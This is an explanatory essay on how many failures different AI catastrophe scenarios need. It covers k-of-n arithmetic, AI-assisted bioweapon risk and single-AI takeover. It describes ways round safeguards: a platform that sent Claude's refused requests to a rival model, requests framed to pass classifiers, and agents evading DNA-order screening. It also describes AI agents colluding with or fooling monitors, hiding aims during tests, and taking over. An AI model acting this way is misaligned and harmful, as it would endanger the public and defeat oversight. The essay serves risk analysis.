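# How many failures different AI catastrophe scenarios need: one, several or all

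## One failure, several failures or all: the three conditions

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could cause civilisation-scale harm: mass death, the collapse of organised society, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In some scenarios, a terrorist group builds a weapon with an AI model's help. In others, a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, ends up in power. Other scenarios involve no attack, and people gradually lose their place in the economy and in government. Researchers call a scenario a threat model when it specifies who or what causes the harm, by what steps and past which defences.

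Threat models differ in how many failures a catastrophe requires. In some, one careless company might be enough. In others, several companies must fail in the same period, or nearly every safeguard and government must fail. Each additional actor adds to the danger when a single failure is enough, and the least careful one may decide the outcome. If everything must fail, one protection that holds will prevent the disaster, however poor the rest are.

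Measures that guard against one scenario can also make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post on possible routes to disaster, gives the tension between control and distribution as its main example. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties means fewer people could misuse them, but it also concentrates power in those parties. Someone who fears concentrated power most would instead want wide access and openness about what governments and laboratories do with AI.

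### At least k of n

In every case, the catastrophe happens if at least k of n units fail. The units are whatever one decides to count, such as developers, models, deployments, safeguards, firms or states. If k is 1, a single failure is enough, and the scenario has an any-failure condition. If k equals n, every unit has to fail, and the scenario has an all-failure condition. If k is in between, the scenario has a threshold condition. Which condition applies is an empirical question, largely about what one failed unit can do to the others, and people who agree on the arithmetic often disagree about it.

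Engineers sort machines in the same way. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, describes a general k-out-of-n structure with the series structure at one extreme and the parallel structure at the other. Engineers usually define k as the number of components that must work, not the number that must fail. A series structure needs all its components, so any failure stops it, while a parallel structure stops only when all its components have failed. NASA's *Binomial k out of n successes* gives an intermediate example, in which a military planner has eight helicopters for a rescue and needs six. Each helicopter lasts the mission with probability 0.80, so the rescue succeeds with probability 0.797. In terms of failures, this is a threshold condition with n = 8 and k = 3, and the probability that at least three helicopters fail is 0.203.

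To put numbers on the conditions in general, suppose that each unit fails with probability p during some stated period, and that the units are independent, so that one failure carries no information about the others. All n units hold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one fails, so

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that every unit fails is a plain product:

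P(all fail) = pⁿ.

For a threshold, start with the chance that exactly j units fail. A particular set of j units fails while the other n − j hold with probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and there are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) such sets. Adding up the cases from k to n gives what statisticians call the binomial tail:

P(at least k fail) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n.

The any-failure probability grows quickly with n, and it can do so even when nobody is malicious or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of agents who all want the common good and can each launch some initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful initiative therefore happens if even one agent overestimates its value by enough.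 With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the companies that build the most advanced AI, applies the argument to those companies. Even if all of them were purely altruistic, having more uncoordinated firms would raise the odds that one of them takes a harmful step by mistake.

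Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where an initiative needs everyone and any one agent can spoil it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The same is true of a safety agreement that works only if every developer keeps to it. If ten developers sign, one defection still ends the agreement, so the ten signatures are not ten layers of protection.

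### The same average with a shared cause

If ten units each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The chance of at least three is about 0.0115. The chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

In the next example, the units share conditions that affect how likely they are to fail. With probability 0.1, conditions are bad for all of them (for example, every developer has copied the same flawed training method), and each unit fails with probability 0.41. With probability 0.9, conditions are good, and each fails with probability 0.01. Each unit's overall probability of failure is still 0.05, because 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. Someone who studied only one unit could not tell whether the units fail independently.

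The formulas still work within each set of conditions, and the overall probability is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each set of conditions is. At least one of the ten fails with probability 0.995 in bad conditions and 0.096 in good ones, which averages to about 0.19. At least three fail with probability 0.85 in bad conditions and almost never in good ones, so the total is about 0.085. All ten fail with probability 0.41¹⁰ in bad conditions, or about 0.00013, and bad conditions have a probability of one in ten, so the total is about 0.000013. The last column of the table adds an extreme case, in which the ten units either all fail or all hold, so they behave as one.

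| Condition | Independent units | Shared cause | Units that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure (k = 1) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Threshold (k = 3) | 0.0115 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| All fail (k = 10) | 10⁻¹³ | 0.000013 | 0.05 |

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In this example, the shared cause more than halves the probability of at least one failure, raises the probability of reaching the threshold number of failures about sevenfold, and multiplies the probability of every failure occurring by more than a hundred million.

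The expected number of failures is half a failure per period in both cases, but a shared cause concentrates them in fewer periods. A period with any failures has 1.25 of them on average when the units are independent, and about 2.7 when they share a cause. With the shared cause, more periods have no failures at all, which lowers the risk of catastrophe if a single failure is enough to cause one. But the periods that do have failures tend to have more of them, which raises the risk if a catastrophe takes three failures or ten.

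Daglish and Li (2005), in *Probability of default as a function of correlation*, proved the general result in a standard model of corporate bonds, where each firm's fortunes depend on one common factor and the firm's own luck. As the common factor's weight increases, the probability that every firm defaults always rises and the probability that at least one defaults always falls. The effect on the probability that at least k of n firms default depends on the threshold. In a large enough group, a little correlation raises that probability if k/n is above the individual default rate and lowers it if k/n is below.

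Both effects appear with a hundred units, the same 5% average and the same shared cause. The average period now has five failures, so three is a low threshold, and the shared cause cuts the probability of at least three from 0.88 to 0.17. Twenty is a high threshold, and the shared cause raises the probability of at least that many from about one in ten million to about one in ten. Daglish and Li found that for high thresholds the probability can also rise with correlation and then fall, as in the middle row of the table, where it goes from 0.0115 to 0.085 and then down to 0.05.

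Very small all-failure probabilities therefore deserve suspicion. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that a single event disables all ten units, the all-failure probability is at least one in a million, not 10⁻¹³. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that common-cause failures can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and gives the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as an example. NASA makes the same point with its helicopters by asking whether the calculation considered common causes. It did not, so the 0.797 leaves out the risk of a sandstorm grounding the whole fleet.

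Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the arithmetic to AI. They imagined ten safety techniques, each of which would be enough on its own if it worked and each of which fails with probability 0.1. If the techniques fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as for one technique alone. A single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would then be ten times less likely to fail than all ten together. How far real safeguards share weaknesses is an empirical question.

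The number of failures needed for a catastrophe affects what a developer has to prove. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify deploying an advanced system, describes a set-up where three different models would all have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. The developer monitors how often unrelated misbehaviour occurs and argues that it is too rare for three cases to coincide. The developer must also rule out related misbehaviour, which is harder. For instance, an AI agent might collude with the watchdog models that check its actions, or find one trick that fools all of them.

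### What counts as one unit

These probabilities mean little without a definition of a unit, and the choice of unit can change which condition applies. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model, and a catastrophe follows if most of the copies turn against their users. This is a threshold condition with a high k if each copy is a unit, but if the model is the unit, then n is 1 and a single failure is enough. The second description is usually more accurate, because the copies have the same trained parameters and will tend to fail in the same circumstances.

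Systems from different companies can be partly in this position too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research that connects AI safety with AI ethics, cites a warning that agents built partly on the same components could share vulnerabilities and failure modes. The review found only six papers connecting the two fields that addressed the wider theme that individually safe systems can still be unsafe collectively. The formulas require the number of independent systems, which is mostly unknown, although the total number of systems is easy to look up.

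The definition also needs a time period. If ten independent units each have a 5% chance of failing per year, the probability that at least one fails is 0.40 over one year but 0.994 over ten, because there are then a hundred chances to fail. Calling a developer "95% safe" is therefore close to useless without specifying the period.

The conditions can also be combined. For example, any one of ten developers might be able to cause a catastrophe, but only if all three of its safeguards failed. Engineers draw such cases as a fault tree, with the catastrophe at the top and gates below it that show how smaller failures combine. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of the failures beneath it occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to model catastrophes from AI far more capable than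 humans.

Nesting makes the effect of correlation depend on where in the tree it sits. Let each of the thirty safeguards fail with probability 0.1:

- If all thirty are independent, a given developer fails with probability 0.001, and at least one of the ten fails with probability 0.01.
- If the three safeguards inside each developer always fail together, while the developers remain independent of one another, each developer fails with probability 0.1 and the overall figure jumps to 0.65.
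- If all ten developers also fail together, it drops back to 0.1.

Here, weaknesses shared within a developer raised the risk of catastrophe, while weaknesses shared between developers lowered it, but only because one developer's failure was enough to cause this catastrophe.

A nested scenario has no single k. With ten developers and three safeguards at each, three failures are enough to cause the catastrophe if they all occur at the same developer. Twenty failures would not cause it if two occurred at each developer, but twenty-one guarantee it. Quoting only the minimum or only the number that guarantees catastrophe would mislead. It is safer to state the condition at each level, which here is that all the safeguards fail at one or more developers.

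### Which outcome counts as the catastrophe

The number of failures needed also depends on which outcome counts as the catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it.

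A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and the survivors might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption need not lead to the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse need not lead to extinction, because people are scattered and some depend on modern infrastructure far more than others. Anyone who argues that a scenario ends in extinction therefore has to explain what happens to the survivors of the first disaster.

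Each harder endpoint therefore adds barriers. For a disaster that starts with a misaligned system, Sienicki and Sienicki list failures of technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention, followed by a failure of preservation or recovery. The list is illustrative, and some routes skip parts of it. For example, a model that obeys a murderous user has no alignment failure in their sense. But the list shows how one scenario can have an any-failure condition for mass death and close to an all-failure condition for extinction. People who disagree about whether "one failure is enough" may just have different endpoints in mind.

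Their accounting makes the extra step explicit. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three permanent endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on these terms. For illustration, if P(C) is 0.40, the any-failure figure, and Q is 0.99, the catastrophe contributes 0.004 to the risk of a permanent endpoint, a hundredth of the risk of the catastrophe itself. Q is the weak point in this calculation because recovery may depend on the same institutions that failed to prevent the disaster, so a value of Q estimated for an average world could be too high.

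The term P(E without C) is needed because permanent disempowerment can happen without a prior disaster. People could stay numerous and prosperous while handing one decision after another to automated systems, until they have no workable way to take those decisions back. Permanent disempowerment does not fall between mass death and extinction on a scale of severity, and the number of failures it needs has to be worked out separately.

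### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

Writers on AI risk often draw a similar distinction using terms from logic. The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster occurs only if several conditions all hold, so the disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. The entry gives Joseph Carlsmith's argument as its conjunctive example and Nate Soares's as its disjunctive one.

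Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
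| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

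The multiplication does not assume that the premises are independent, because each figure is conditional on the premises before it. But Carlsmith warns that it is hard to imagine fully a world in which the earlier premises are true, and that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case a longer list lowers the product regardless of the facts. Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Varying the guesses for individual premises from low to high moved the product from about 1% to about 40%.

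Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, instead lists three requirements for humanity to survive. The state of the world has to allow a safe deployment, researchers have to solve the technical alignment problem in time, and the organisations that build the systems have to recognise a real solution and act on it. Each requirement breaks down into several more. He thinks failing almost any of them leads to ruin, and puts the probability of ruin above 90%.

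If any one failure can cause a disaster, survival requires every success, so correlation also affects Soares's number, but in the opposite direction. If ten independent things must go right and each does so with probability 0.95, humanity survives with probability 0.60. With the shared cause from the worked example, that rises to 0.81. Soares agrees that the successes are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, but replies that this competence looks low, which makes the successes unlikely even though they are correlated. That is a judgement about governments and companies that a formula can't confirm or refute.

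Neither model directly counts the kind of failures that k counts. One of Carlsmith's conditions is that there are strong incentives to build powerful AI, but the existence of those incentives isn't a safeguard failure. The fourth premise is about "some" deployed systems, so one system could satisfy it. The fifth is about their power-seeking in aggregate, so the damage could come from one system or thousands. The EA Forum entry notes that real disasters can mix the two forms, with one route that needs two conditions together and another that needs only a third condition. An argument with six steps can therefore describe a catastrophe that one misaligned AI model causes alone, and the number of steps doesn't show how many developers, AI models or safeguards have to fail.

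## A bioweapon built with help from an AI model

In this scenario, a person or group wants to start a pandemic and uses an AI model for the expertise they lack. The model has to be capable enough to help and has to answer their questions, but it doesn't need aims of its own. Researchers call what a model adds to its user's abilities "uplift".

People usually class this as an any-failure scenario, with each available model as a unit. If nine developers refuse to help an attacker, the attacker can still go to a tenth. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, compares this to computer security, where defenders have to close every hole and an attacker needs only one. The post also cites a 2025 report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The scenario is close to what Bostrom calls "easy nukes", a technology that would make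 mass destruction easy for small groups.

After a model gives a dangerous answer, the group still has to get materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it, and the defences at each of those stages have to fail. In a fault tree, the models feed an OR gate, whose output feeds an AND gate along with all the later stages. One failure is therefore enough for the group to get help, but it is enough for the whole attack only if the later stages are easy.

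### Getting help from a model

Until September 2026, as far as Anthropic knows, no AI company had published evidence that people might be using its models for biological weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases involving its Claude models.

An attacker who is refused by one AI model can switch to another, as a case from May 2026 shows. One of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's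 developer had set it up to send requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude's refusal therefore changed only which model answered, though how much that helped the scientists depends on how good the other model was.

Safeguards did more in a case involving bird flu. A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all of the exchanges were with some of its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

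The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers:

- A customer of an account reseller had the Opus 5 model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers let it through.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The declared goal was painkillers and other drugs, but some of the molecules were related to toxins that can paralyse.
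- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the people doing it may not know which. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

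The five cases are good evidence that users can get around bans and regional blocks. They are much weaker evidence that anyone is building a weapon, and Anthropic says they do not show that an attack is imminent. The cases involve working scientists, most of whom seem to have institutional support. Such scientists are a different threat from the untrained loner in most discussions of uplift, because they may already have the skills and equipment that the later stages need.

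### Open weights, theft and distillation

Anthropic could at least ban those accounts. Nobody can ban users of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can train it further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. A post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes checking for biological uplift with large trials about twice a year, on the grounds that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial turns out badly. Its author, who helped run one such trial, says this reasoning does not hold for releases that can't be rolled back.

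Specialised biology models raise the same problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that examined 57 leading AI tools for biology in detail. It found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. Other researchers later trained it on such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability.

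A company that wants to release an open model can argue that it adds little to what is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam, the company's open-weight model, with an existing model, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Those limitations make the trial weak evidence for a negative conclusion. Even with larger samples, if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each model can seem to add little while the total help available to novices keeps growing.

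Attackers can steal access to a model. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a key for an AI service from a company's software vendors and used it for about three weeks. Stealing the model's weights would be worse, because the owner of a stolen key can cancel it, but a thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely with nobody watching.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can spread a capability without anyone stealing the model's weights. Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In its own experiments, Claude's safeguards did not carry over to a distilled model, but the model could help with dangerous biology even when the exchanges contained little about biology, because general reasoning ability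 did carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, so independent experiments would be useful.

All of this weakens the protection that careful developers can provide. Even if a developer screens every request perfectly, its model's abilities may turn up in a copy that has no screening. The access failure happens with the first model that is capable enough to matter and that anyone can run without safeguards. It can't be reversed, so after that only the later stages offer protection.

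### The later stages

The later stages can protect a great deal, because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose five stages remain, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. About 3% of attempts then succeed. Having many attackers weakens this protection, since only one has to succeed. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. Small improvements at each stage also compound. If an AI model raises the chance of passing each stage from 50% to 70%, the chance of passing all five rises from 3% to 17%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates for the real ones.

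It is also doubtful that the barriers fail independently, because one model may help with several stages, which makes it a shared cause of failure. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. Someone with such an agent has better odds of getting past several barriers.

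DNA suppliers are an obvious place for a barrier because they turn digital designs into physical material. Most screening programs compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 RAND report, explains that AI design tools make this method less reliable because a sequence can do the same thing as a listed one while looking quite different. Researchers showed that open-source design software could produce variants that screening did not reliably catch, and then patched the gap. Screening also has an any-failure problem. If a customer can take a refused order elsewhere, the least careful supplier sets the level of protection, just as the least careful AI developer does.

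The RAND analysts proposed nine overlapping defences and sorted attackers into six profiles, because different barriers stop different people. Cutting off information and materials may be enough to block a lone attacker with little training. It mostly won't block a state programme, which has its own experts and suppliers, but the threat of retaliation may deter the state. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but easier to disrupt. One attacker may face five real barriers and another two, so a count made for one can't be reused for the other. According to ScholarPeer, several of the defences also weaken if the United States adopts them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

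Public health is the last barrier, and whether it fails depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A fast response might not prevent an outbreak but could keep it from becoming a pandemic. The RAND report covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, so an attack that killed thousands before doctors contained it would not count. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures that use AI. These defenses help against natural outbreaks and every kind of attacker, whichever AI model the attacker used.

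### Trials with novices

Researchers have most closely studied how much protection the laboratory stage gives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

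Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. Experts had expected 27%, and skilled forecasters 12%.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on some partial measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated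 that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes this as some assurance that mid-2025 models had no large effect on success across the core tasks.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the AI group's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, using only a computer, and then join them in the laboratory. Sixty participants got as far as requesting materials, and according to the original analysis, 56 of them had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the laboratory work.

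The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part, but it could be as high as 41%. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

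This undermines the most comforting reading of the trial, that the AI advice was good and novices lacked the manual skill to use it. It doesn't show what would happen with better advice. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, only 12 (41%) finished the task. Those 29 found the right approach despite the models' mistakes, so they were probably more able than the others. The 41% rate may therefore be too high for the rest, which is consistent with Rodriguez and colleagues' wording. If it did hold for all 60, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12, which would double the success rate on one task out of three. Only a new trial with current models could settle how large the effect is.

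Studies done entirely on computers find much more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

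Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards failed 89.6% of the time, since someone who never mentioned a refusal may not have asked for anything that should have triggered one. The study also can't show that a better answer leads to a working experiment, because nobody carried one out.

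The two studies used models of roughly the same generation but got different results on similar tasks involving DNA fragments. On a test of designing fragments, Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. In Active Site's laboratory, people with similar models kept choosing the wrong fragments. The tasks were not identical, but another likely reason for the difference is who used the models. Zhang and colleagues gave their coding tasks to people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program, and such people may be better at giving a model the right information and noticing when it is wrong. If so, the uplift from a given model depends partly on its users, and will grow as people get used to working with AI even if the models stay the same.

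### Is lack of hands-on skill still a barrier?

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down, from a steady hand to an expert's sense of why an experiment has gone wrong. If building a weapon requires a lot of it, a model that only produces text can't supply what the builder lacks.

SecureBio's scientists think that people rely far too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, while learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but the paper argues that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the foundational skills.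 Those skills are common. About 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

Some of the trial evidence supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Automation may also replace some handwork. In three laboratory checks, Liu and colleagues ran code written by an OpenAI model on a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled the intended DNA.

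The best evidence on the other side is that more than 93% of each group in Active Site's study failed to complete the core sequence. Participants had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and as many attempts as they liked at tasks that were in some ways simpler than the real ones. They also did the tasks separately, and never had to set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Chan and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and concluded that AI helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

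Both sides can be right about the skills they have in mind. The barrier looks real for one untrained person with a few weeks, but much less reliable against many people or a patient group. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. At that rate, if ten novices worked separately, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would complete the tasks, though this falls far short of building a weapon.

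In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The predicted increase in overall risk is smaller than the uplift at the laboratory stage, as one would expect if other barriers remain or if many of the outbreaks the forecasters had in mind don't involve novices using AI.

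Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts already know most of the basics and would gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting, but even a modest gain could matter more for them because they also have laboratories and colleagues. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief danger, however, in less-skilled actors and states.

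The Active Site trial can't settle that disagreement, because it recruited only novices. METR's post calls for trials with teams of experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Until such trials exist, there will be better evidence on how many barriers remain for novices, who face the most, than for experts.

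## Takeover by a single AI system

A takeover by a single AI system needs no malicious person, unlike the bioweapon scenario, in which a person supplies the intent and the AI model supplies some of the skill. A misaligned system gains control of the world because everyone else together is too weak to stop it. If one such system is enough, the takeover can happen even when every other system behaves well, so the scenario has an any-failure condition. The main dispute is whether one system could ever be that strong.

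### From "could" to "would"

Carlsmith (2024) sets out the usual argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. At some point, a developer will build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, humanity is safe only if that AI chooses not to try, whereas before that point locks, monitors and armies offer some protection whatever an AI's goals are. Carlsmith calls the advantage unilateral if one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents, and distinguishes this from advantages that only groups of AI systems can have.

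In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, calls the first such occasion the "first critical try". He argues that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but that once a system is dangerous enough, its failure kills everyone, leaving no second attempt. One of his examples of such a system is one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas are right.

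The phrase "first critical try" can make the problem sound harder than this argument alone shows. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the further premise that tests on weaker or confined systems can't give enough confidence about a system able to take over.

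One reason to accept that premise is that a system with hidden aims might behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity. But ordinary training may not produce such aims. In that case, the first critical try would go well even if nobody had learned how to remove hidden aims, though going ahead without knowing whether the system had them would still be risky.

The danger may not begin at a single moment. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so Carlsmith suggests that there could be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Developers might not notice the first critical try, and surviving it would not end the danger, because the next system could be more powerful.

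### When many copies are one agent

Companies run many copies of a model at once, so a takeover by "one system" could involve thousands of them. Carlsmith treats a set of copies as a single agent if they belong to the same lineage and are working towards the same consequences in the world, described without reference to any particular copy. The rule covers copies of the same weights, updated versions that keep the goals, and new agents that old ones trained to share those goals. It doesn't cover systems from different companies that happen to share a goal, or copies that each pursue only their own interests. Carlsmith compares this to human clones, where clones of an altruist would count as the same agent but clones of an egoist would not.

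Suppose ten thousand copies of a misaligned model take over a company's data centres. If they share one impartial goal, they count as a single agent that has failed, and the fault may trace back to a single training run. If each copy's goal is to control the computers itself, there are ten thousand agents, which would have to cooperate or at least avoid getting in each other's way. Only the first case fits the any-failure scenario, although an observer might see the same events in both.

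The rule also matters for safeguards, since a company might use some copies of a model to check the work of others. If all the copies share a misaligned goal, the checkers are part of the agent they are checking, and adding more of them gives no independent protection. Carlsmith admits the rule is rough. Applying it also requires knowing a model's goals, which is what developers find hardest to establish.

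A takeover by a single AI system can result from the actions of more than one developer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a group that deploys a powerful system lacking one key ability. Around the same time, a second group publishes an open-source algorithm. The first group's system learns from it, gains the missing ability and becomes unstoppable. Neither group is solely responsible, and a rule that made each developer test only its own product could miss the danger.

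### More developers, and the least cautious one

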